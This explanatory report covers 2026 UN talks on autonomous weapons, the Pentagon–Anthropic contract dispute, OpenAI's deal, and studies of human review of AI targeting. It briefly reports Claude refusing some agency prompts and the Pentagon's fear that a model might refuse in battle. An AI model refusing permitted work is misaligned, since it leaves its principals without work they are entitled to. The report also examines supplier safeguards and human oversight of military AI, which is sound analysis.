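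Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on cuts to widely supported provisions, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The final text no longer refers to design and development, to ethical considerations, or to the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of the weapons. It also refers only to humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts referred to international law as a whole.

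Dropping design and development may matter most in practice, because a commander can limit a drone to three hours only if an engineer has given it a clock and a way to stop. The narrower scope affects the tests of imminence and necessity, which apply to individual killings mainly under human rights law. Soldiers who use an autonomous weapon while policing a riot are still bound by that law, but the report gives them no guidance on it. Without the reference to ethics, the text also provides less basis for the understanding test, which no body of law requires.

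The chair deleted a paragraph that Austria described as dealing with manufacturing and other issues. The December text had provided that states "shall refrain" from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that they cannot use lawfully. On 3 September, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained that delegates could not agree on the verb. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it is treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. He suggested that future negotiators might take the paragraph up. He also softened a paragraph on understanding these weapons, because understanding is "difficult to ensure", so that states would have to ensure only that people *can* understand them.

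Before the group adopted the definition, the chair made it more precise by putting several understandings on record, according to another United Nations transcript. Under these, the definition depends on what a system can do, not what its designers intended. A weapon is not covered merely because it attacks a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation, if the people planning the attack chose that group. It is covered if they chose only a class of targets and the system determines which members of that class to attack. This distinction is close to the US one between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

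Delegates disagreed about how much they had achieved. The chair presented the report the following week and called it "a monumental result", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had brought far-reaching changes at the last minute, and that the outcome was well below its expectations. But Austria also wanted to use the text as the basis for negotiations, and Human Rights Watch thought it was sufficient for that.

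### Legal force

The report creates no new law. It only recommends that the parties consider and endorse its elements, without prejudice to later discussions. The Reuters journalist Le Poidevin (2026) described the text as non-binding when the last year of talks began, and in September France reminded the group that its mandate did not include negotiating a treaty.

Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new obligations and that the word "must" in the text reflects duties a state already has. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the detailed rules on targeting, and it did not want the report to be used as evidence that those rules bind all states as customary law.

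Humanitarian law binds every state that uses these weapons, even without a new agreement. The elements may also have some practical influence, since a military lawyer reviewing a new drone now has an agreed list of limits to check for. But a state that complies with its existing obligations can ignore the list without breaking any rule.

### The November conference

The CCW's parties hold a Review Conference every five years, and by the 2026 conference a majority of them supported a treaty. In September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, as Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reported. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 such states, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties.

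Support looks wider still by other measures. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, counts 130 countries in favour of some kind of legally binding instrument. UN General Assembly resolutions in 2023 and 2024 affirmed that humanitarian law applies to these weapons. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that called for states to negotiate an instrument, according to an ICRC statement quoted by Anews. Such resolutions do not bind states, and a government can vote for one without intending to sign a treaty. The figure of 76 is the best guide to how many states were ready to start on this text.

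Campaigners asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that without a negotiating mandate, the talks would continue to stall while development and deployment of the weapons expanded. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), a dozen states supported the one-year deadline, and a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

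Løvold, who works for a group that favours a treaty, gives the fullest account of how the proposal was cut back. By Thursday evening delegates had put its operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday they discussed a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. Under the draft at about two o'clock on Saturday morning, states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had gone by half past three. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

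Much of this happened behind closed doors, so the account of who objected to what depends heavily on Løvold. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference's president confirmed some delegations had opposed the word "negotiate". It also reports that both the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement.

Under the new mandate, the expert group has two years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. Løvold replies that Russia and the United States can each veto a binding instrument. Both are right, but the veto seems to matter more, because the states that refused to negotiate a treaty in 2026 would have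 to accept one in 2028. The group's history is also discouraging. Pakistan's delegate recalled in March that a 2023 session had run past one in the morning and ended with delegates "deleting almost everything" from the report.

### The argument over binding rules

Russia gave its reasons in September, arguing that international law already applies fully to weapons that use AI and that there is no convincing case for restricting them in advance. It also expects such weapons to reduce the harm that humanitarian law seeks to limit, presumably because they may be more accurate. It accepts that humans must control them but wants each state to decide on the form and method of control. The United States likewise argues that existing law is enough.

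Austria replied that without common rules there will be a "myriad of national approaches", which could undermine the law that Russia relies on. Belgium added that commanders need a clear framework because they will be held to account when something goes wrong, and that arms manufacturers and AI developers are also asking for guidance.

Existing law leaves important questions open, including how much of the legal assessment a commander can complete at activation. The ICRC and Sari disagree on this, so launching a drone may be lawful under one reading and unlawful under the other. A treaty could settle the question, but only if its drafters were more precise than they have been so far. Simply copying "context-appropriate human judgement and control" into a protocol would make the phrase binding without resolving the uncertainty.

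Russia's point about accuracy is a good reason not to ban all autonomous weapons, but the main treaty proposals would not do that. It is a weaker objection to limits on area and duration, because a drone that recognises launchers well can still do so within such limits.

Türkiye rejects the idea that the group's work should be a step towards a binding instrument, and wants any document to record only the areas where states already agree. It stated that the report should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" over a weapon at every phase of its use, and that a weapon may act autonomously within parameters that a human authorised beforehand. This is a fair reading of the elements, at least as they stood in December. Those who want control over every critical function are asking for a stricter rule than the one states were drafting. They would reply that parameters set in advance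 cannot cover what the commander failed to foresee, such as a bus that stops beside the launcher an hour after take-off.

China instead separates unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. In a 2022 paper to the expert group, it gave the unacceptable kind five characteristics: the weapon is lethal, it operates without human intervention throughout its task, nobody can terminate it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, which seems to be the intended meaning, hardly any would qualify. Harpy, for example, cannot be called back, but it attacks only radars and doesn't learn. Indiscriminate weapons are also already unlawful, so banning this category would add little. The definition is still useful because it shows that China accepts the principle of a prohibition. In September China supported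 developing rules for new technologies within the CCW, provided that states agree on the next steps by consensus.

### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC has the most developed proposal for a treaty, which would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon. The first is unpredictable weapons, whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The ICRC is particularly concerned about weapons that keep learning after activation, because a user who cannot tell what a weapon will respond to cannot direct it at a military target or limit its effects. The second is weapons designed or used to target people directly. The ICRC would ban these because a person's legal status can change in the seconds before a strike, for example when a soldier drops his rifle and raises his hands, and a stored profile is badly suited to detecting this.

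All other autonomous weapons would have limits on their targets and on the duration, area and scale of their operation. Armies could use them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. A human would have to supervise them and be able to intervene in time, or, where necessary, the weapons would have to destroy or neutralise themselves.

Even this proposal would not require a human to approve each attack. A ship's crew could leave Phalanx in automatic mode, as they do now. For weapons aimed at people, however, the ban has much the same effect as requiring approval, because a human would have to select any soldier an army wanted to attack. The ban would not cover a drone that hunts rocket launchers, because it targets an object, so the three crew members could still die without anyone having chosen to kill them.

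Opponents can object that the ban on targeting people is too broad, because enemy soldiers are ordinarily lawful targets and an emptied stretch of front may have no civilians to confuse them with. The ICRC's point about surrender still applies there, however, even if an attacker has cleared the area of civilians. The state negotiators have mostly avoided the question. The December text would have states restrict these weapons to "military objects", which, read literally, excludes soldiers. Some observers still thought the text needed an explicit prohibition, and Stop Killer Robots complained in August that the group had not addressed weapons that target people.

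The ICRC argues against waiting to regulate autonomous weapons, pointing out that states banned blinding lasers before armies used them widely. That precedent fits autonomous weapons less well each year, since several kinds are already in service. Anti-personnel mines are a closer parallel. States first restricted them, and many later agreed to ban them after long experience of the harm they caused.

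### A way round the veto

Supporters can start negotiations without consensus. According to Stop Killer Robots, Article 8 of the CCW allows any party to propose a protocol in writing, and the UN Secretary-General must then ask all the others for their views. If at least 65 agree, he convenes a negotiating conference, which is also open to states outside the convention. The 70 parties that favoured negotiations in September would be enough if nearly all of them were willing to proceed despite objections from Russia and the United States.

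Some states may not join a treaty negotiated in another forum. Russia has argued that taking the issue to other forums would be counterproductive, and the United Kingdom wants a way forward that keeps the consensus reached in September. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and the countries with some of the most advanced weapons might stay out. Supporters could still reasonably prefer a treaty that binds most states over an instrument that binds none, especially if the treaty makes manufacturers and allied armies in the member states more reluctant to handle weapons that others have banned.

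## Can AI suppliers require human sign-off through their contracts?

An AI supplier can forbid the military to use its model in attacks that no human has authorised. However, the supplier may be unable to tell whether the military complies, and the military can refuse to buy on those terms. In 2026 a disagreement over contract terms led to a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed any lawful use, Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". A federal appeals court upheld that decision in September.

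### What a supplier can enforce

The simplest limit is a usage policy, a list of things that customers agree not to do with the model. The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024, partly through other companies' platforms, and those companies agreed to a special version of Anthropic's policy. This version permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, which the ordinary policy restricts more tightly, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

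This policy had only the force of a contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot enforce it technically and cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do. A supplier can end a contract when the customer breaches it, but only if it learns of the breach. If an officer on a classified network used Claude to choose targets for an unsupervised drone, Anthropic might learn of it only from press reports, or not at all. A more detailed clause could help, for example by requiring the Pentagon to log who approved each target and let an auditor with a security clearance read the log.

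A supplier can also train a model to refuse certain requests. The refusals then go wherever the model goes, including onto networks that the supplier can't reach. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with it on a fix. But a model has only its input to go on. If software sends it a picture and asks whether the vehicle is a rocket launcher, nothing in the request need reveal that a missile will follow. (Whether models recognise lethal uses is a separate question, taken up under the understanding test.)

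Anthropic also cannot adjust these refusals remotely. The court found that a deployed Claude model is static and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. To change its behaviour, the company must train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The commercial version also has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, whereas the government version only records a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic cannot see.

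A supplier has more power to enforce its terms if it controls where the model runs. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached its own deal with the Pentagon in February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, describes a model that runs only in the cloud and not on "edge devices", such as a computer inside a drone. OpenAI runs the safety software around the model, including classifiers (programs that detect forbidden uses), which it can update. It expects this arrangement to let it verify independently that the Pentagon stays within OpenAI's limits.

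A drone that depends on a model in the cloud cannot use it to choose targets after jamming cuts the link. OpenAI concludes that its model could not power fully autonomous weapons at all, because they would need a model on the device, but a weapon can be autonomous wherever the computing happens. While the link works, a model in a data centre could pick out a launcher in the drone's video and send back an order to fire. OpenAI would at least have a chance of noticing this if its classifiers recognised the use and its staff could see the results.

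### What Anthropic refused

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

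Anthropic's chief executive publicly explained his refusal the following month. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He added that, without proper oversight, such weapons cannot be trusted to show the judgement that trained troops show every day, and that the guardrails they need do not yet exist. He did not oppose them in principle, because he thought they might one day prove critical to national defence. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but it had not accepted.

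The restriction did not require human sign-off on every attack. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. He called partially autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy. Under this definition, Claude could perhaps help to run a gun like Phalanx while a sailor watched. The Pentagon might also argue that a commander who sets a drone's area and target profile before launch is still in the loop. Even this limit would therefore have needed a clearer account of what the human must approve.

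Common Dreams quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying that the department did not want "to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", which Anthropic had feared. Both sides therefore claimed to oppose roughly the same thing, but they disagreed about whether a supplier could make human involvement a condition of sale.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By an account that the government did not dispute in court, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but warned that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave the company until five o'clock on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that one threat implied Claude was a danger to national security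 and the other implied it was essential.

Anthropic let the deadline pass. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth banned military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the formal justification in a memorandum dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, and that it had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said this referred to a meeting in December 2025 at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of their limits. A commander would have good reason to object to having to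 call a company during an attack. However, the district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes, so it sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The first statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found no such risk, because Anthropic has no access to a model once the Pentagon has it. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public. The most awkward evidence for the government was an email Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation. He wrote of the contract they were still negotiating, "I think we are very close here."

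On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this act covers risks from "any person", and that the majority did not require hostile intent. The majority accepted that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company cannot access the model afterwards. They also concluded that the government had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it spoke out.

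Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied on two incidents. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a possible military operation would breach its terms. The Pentagon feared that lives might be lost if the model refused to cooperate in battle, and the majority found this fear reasonable. The evidence looks weak compared with the California record, in which the refusals involved the commercial model, not the government one. On the operation, that record shows only that an unnamed executive questioned the use of Claude, and it doesn't show why. Amodei confirmed to the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. But the majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in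 the government's favour. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought that the act requires malicious intent.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question. The request appears to have still been pending in early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the California injunction still blocks the first designation, while the second lets the Pentagon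 keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts.

Michael has not softened his position. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic forbids "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. The restrictions he describes are much broader than the two that the parties disputed in court.

The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government may now be able to use the act against American companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. If the appeals ruling stands, a supplier that insists on human authorisation could lose its sale to the Pentagon and also be excluded from other contractors' work. The bills in Congress that followed the dispute would make human authorisation the Pentagon's duty, so that it would not depend on what a supplier can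 negotiate.

### What OpenAI agreed

OpenAI announced its deal with the Pentagon the day after Anthropic's deadline. It lists "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" as one of its "red lines", but the contract wording it has published is weaker. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", and the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or the Pentagon's own policy requires human control.

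The second half of that sentence limits the first half to cases where some other rule already requires human control, so the clause does not itself require a human to approve anything. Directive 3000.09 does not require anyone to approve each attack. If a commander sends out a drone to attack any rocket launcher in a valley, the Pentagon could argue that its policy allows this and that the clause therefore does too. A neighbouring phrase on other "high-stakes decisions" likewise covers only decisions that already need a human's approval. The contract also requires testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, but the directive already requires that.

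OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to today's laws and policies, even if they change later. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, conclude from Supreme Court precedent and a leading treatise on contract law that this appears to be wrong. The contract's wording gives them some support, because it cites the directive by date only in the sentence about testing, while the sentence about human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" in general. If a future secretary rewrote the policy to require less human control, the contract's ban would probably also cover less.

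OpenAI's stronger protection is therefore technical. It keeps the model in the cloud, runs its own safety software and has security-cleared staff "in the loop". They help the government to use the system and improve its safety, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they approve strikes. OpenAI accepted looser terms than Anthropic but kept more control over its system and more ability to check that the terms are followed.

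Hegseth's January order covers any contract for AI services, so other suppliers, such as Google and xAI, face the same demand. He told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised its concerns, but that does not establish what their contracts allow. In February, more than 100 Google workers asked for limits like Anthropic's on the military use of Gemini models, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms as OpenAI.

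### Who should set the limits?

The case for leaving the decision to elected governments rests on accountability. Voters can remove a president who uses weapons badly, and Congress can cut off his money, but neither can remove the head of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a vendor able to withhold critical technology, or set conditions on its use, creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. Disputes over what the terms mean increase that risk. If an officer and a supplier urgently need to settle whether a drone is "fully autonomous", the supplier should not have the final say.

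The best reply is that a condition stated before the sale is not a veto over operations. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. A contract could also let the officer decide during an operation, with an outside review afterwards. A government's freedom to choose its weapons does not oblige every company to make them.

A company's right to withhold its product is strongest when it doubts the product's reliability. Anthropic trained Claude and knows many of the ways it fails, so its warning that the model cannot safely choose targets should carry as much weight as an engine maker's warning about an altitude at which it has never tested the engine. The Pentagon can reply that it also tests these models, knows far more about the battlefield, and may have to accept an imperfect weapon if the alternative is worse. It can fairly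 add that Anthropic's reasons were not purely technical, since the company also told the court that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". But testing a model does not entitle the Pentagon to make Anthropic sell it for choosing targets.

Both arguments depend on how easily the Pentagon can replace the supplier. If it can switch at once, the company's refusal doesn't threaten anyone's control of the military, but it also won't prevent the use that the company objects to. If the Pentagon can't switch, the refusal may work, and the complaint about unelected executives becomes a serious one. In 2026 the Pentagon was somewhere between the two. Hegseth allowed six months for the change, and US forces kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting that Freedom Bunker repeats.

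## When is a human approval a real decision?

An approval is a real decision if the person who gives it could have noticed a mistake and stopped the attack. The person needs enough information about the target, enough time to examine it, an understanding of how the system works and fails, and the authority to refuse, and the refusal must take effect. The bills in Congress mostly specify who must approve or supervise. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) points out that they don't specify how much time, information and independence an operator needs. Current US policy has a larger gap for software that only recommends targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems* notes that Directive 3000.09 does not cover such software, even though the software now shapes decisions to kill.

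### What the reviewer needs

Suppose software has marked a truck in a farmyard as a rocket launcher and sent the target to a lieutenant for approval. Her screen shows a picture with a box around the truck and a score of 92. If the picture is nine hours old and the screen doesn't show its age, she has no reason to suspect that the truck has left or that a family has come home. The score doesn't help her much, because it is the software's conclusion and she needs the evidence, including when the picture was taken, the other sources, and anything that counts against the identification.

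She also sees only what the software shows her. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes workflows in which AI filters the options before a commander weighs them. The lieutenant can refuse the truck, but she can't pick a more important launcher that the software ranked too low to show her.

The time the operator needs depends on the case. A launcher on an empty plain might take her half a minute. A truck outside a block of flats might take an hour if she has to ask for a new image and wait for it. A comfortable average review time is therefore of little use if she cannot spend far longer on the hard cases.

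A lieutenant approving a strike does not need to know the mathematics inside the software, but she does need to know when it tends to be wrong. Just Security reports that in early testing, the Maven Smart System correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Knowing this, she would be suspicious of a high score from the software in snow. Campaigners want treaty rules to cover such knowledge, and Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) calls users' functional understanding of a system a key component of human control.

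An operator can have formal authority to refuse a strike but little power to prevent it. If she has to justify every refusal to a colonel but can approve with one click, she has a reason to approve. If a refused target goes back into the queue and a colleague approves it an hour later, she has only delayed the strike. The system's default also matters. If she runs out of time, a system that requires her approval does not fire, whereas the Phalanx naval gun fires unless a sailor stops it.

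A strike on an elementary school in Minab, during the US-Israeli war against Iran, may show how an attack can go ahead despite warnings. According to reporting cited by Just Security, commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike. Nobody has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error, and the Pentagon had not announced that its investigation was complete when the Just Security article appeared.

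### Why the weapon and the setting matter

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, begin with three roles for the human. The human must guard against failure, because software that has learned from data can make bizarre mistakes that a person would easily spot. The human must also bear responsibility, since otherwise the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer can each plead that they played only a small part. Finally, the human acts as a moral agent, and Amoroso and Tamburrini hold that only a moral agent should make decisions affecting people's lives, bodies and property.

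A lieutenant who hurriedly approves a target after a glance can be blamed for the attack, but her approval is hardly a safeguard. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* reports the reverse worry, that soldiers who can blame a machine will take less care.

To decide how much control a weapon needs, Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

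1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests alternative targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a human must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a human supervises and can override it.
5. A program selects and attacks targets according to goals that people set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

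The default would be level 1 or 2. States could agree on exceptions, each with its own rule about the mission, the place and how the weapon works. Level 3 might be enough for a target that planners have already located, or for a target of opportunity in a simple setting where a human confirms that no civilians are present. Level 4 might be enough for a gun like Phalanx that defends an occupied ship or base. Level 5 would never be enough. Weapons that loiter, learn or work in swarms would generally need more control because their behaviour is harder to predict.

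They vary the requirement because a single rule would be either too loose or too strict. The Dutch government has placed human control mainly in the planning of an attack, which gives humans little control over strikes on targets that appear later. Requiring a human to approve every shot would prohibit Phalanx's automatic mode.

Under this scheme, a human would have to choose the particular launcher that a loitering drone attacks, and the drone would have to hold its fire if jamming cut the link. Harpy would fail altogether. The scheme is much stricter than the elements states adopted in September 2026, and militaries that expect jamming would resist it. Amoroso and Tamburrini have good reason to be strict with loitering weapons, because the scene below can change more the longer a weapon flies. But their exceptions depend on international agreement, and states have struggled to agree on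 much less ambitious measures.

The levels also don't measure how carefully a person reviews the targets. An officer who takes a minute to pick six of ten targets offered by Maven is at level 2, near the top of the scale, while a colleague who spends an hour deciding whether to approve one target is only at level 3. Amoroso and Tamburrini want separate rules on training and design, so that operators get understandable information about how the machine processes data and why it suggests an attack, but they consider the human's place in the final step the most important issue. For decision-support systems, the quality of the review seems at least as important.

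### Four reviewers and 4,000 targets

Suppose a headquarters has four reviewers who each work ten hours a day, giving them 2,400 minutes in total. If software nominates 400 targets a day, they can spend six minutes on each, but if it nominates 4,000, they have only 36 seconds for each.

| Nominations a day | Time per target | Time per reviewer if two people check each target | Reviewers needed for six minutes per target |
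|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 6 minutes | 3 minutes | 4 |
| 1,000 | 2 minutes 24 seconds | 1 minute 12 seconds | 10 |
| 4,000 | 36 seconds | 18 seconds | 40 |

These figures overstate the time available for each review, because they assume that nobody takes a break, waits for a picture to load or talks to a colleague. A reviewer can study the picture, check the date of each source and look for signs of civilians in six minutes, but in 36 seconds she can only read the summary.

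The number of wrongful approvals may grow much faster than the number of nominations. Suppose that 5% of nominations are wrong, and that a reviewer catches 80% of the wrong ones when given six minutes for each nomination but only 20% when given 36 seconds. With 400 nominations at six minutes each, 20 are wrong and four get through. With 4,000 at 36 seconds each, 200 are wrong and 160 get through. Ten times as many nominations lead to forty times as many wrongful approvals, even though the software is no less accurate. The catch rates are invented, but wrongful approvals will grow faster than nominations whenever less time makes reviewers worse at finding errors.

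Real volumes are within this range. According to Just Security, the US reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran, ten times what it could process before Maven. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a 20-person team using Maven did targeting work that had required 2,000 people in 2003. It also quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, as saying that humans will always make the final decisions, while AI can turn work that took hours or days "into seconds". He didn't say how much of the saved time came from shortening human review.

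Automation could also give reviewers more time to think. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes a hope that AI will handle technical details and free people for larger questions, such as compliance with humanitarian law. In the example, if software found the trucks and matched the maps while the four reviewers still handled 400 targets, they could spend more of the six minutes per target on those questions. This works only if commanders use the saved labour to improve reviews rather than to add targets.

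### Do people defer to machines?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite contrary evidence. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to rely on it. Both have contributed to deaths. In 2003 the US Patriot missile system was involved in two accidents that killed three people. Its automated identification failed, and its crews' established practice was to default to the automated settings. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

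*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on the question in a military setting. It surveyed roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by features such as the shape of the tail. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, they received advice from a human analyst or an AI, which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

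People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. How far they followed the AI varied with their background in AI (their knowledge, familiarity and experience). The predicted chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for people with more, and fell to 16% for people with the most. People who had done well in practice also switched less. A short introduction to AI might make operators more trusting before it makes them more critical. However, the researchers measured background rather than assigning it, so other differences between people may explain part of the pattern. Switching also isn't necessarily an error, since the advice was right about half the time.

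In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, right or wrong, and the civilians did so in 9.0%. The researchers used a model to estimate the chance of following the AI when it was wrong, adjusting for practice scores, AI background and other differences. It was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

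The cadets' training may explain this large gap, but the study can't isolate its effect because the civilians had taken the survey earlier, in 2022, and West Point selects its students. Unlike officers in a war, the cadets were answering a survey for a little course credit, and nobody would die if they were wrong.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when they were told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they were told it was still in testing. In the experiment, the advice was equally likely to be wrong under both descriptions. Kahn and colleagues regard the difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but it apparently shows that future officers rely on assurances about testing, which will help them only if the assurances are accurate.

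Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This figure probably overstates algorithm aversion. The analysis includes 516 cadet trials, which is about the total number of easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right from the start had no reason to change their answer, but may still have been counted as rejecting good advice.

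The study closest to actual targeting is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments using a replica of a real military decision-support system, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*. A summary by one of the researchers, in Shereshevsky (2026), *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. The summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

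This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically trust a machine more than a person, but weaker evidence that their approvals are sound. The study compared two sources of advice, and a soldier could be too quick to approve both. More information made participants as willing to follow the software as human officers, but that helps civilians only if the software is right. Shereshevsky himself urges caution because this is a single study with clear limitations.

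The aircraft experiments may also understate automation bias in real use, because their AI was wrong about half the time and an army would presumably field a more accurate one. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. An operator who has approved 500 correct nominations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. None of these studies tested reviewers in the tenth hour of a shift with hundreds of targets still waiting.

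### What happened with Lavender?

Lavender is an Israeli system that handles intelligence on suspected members of armed groups in Gaza. The main allegations about it come from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, whose accounts the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on 3 April 2024. They alleged that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man. Later writers often repeat these figures. *Black Box Warfare* does so in a passage that a reader quotes on Schneier's blog.

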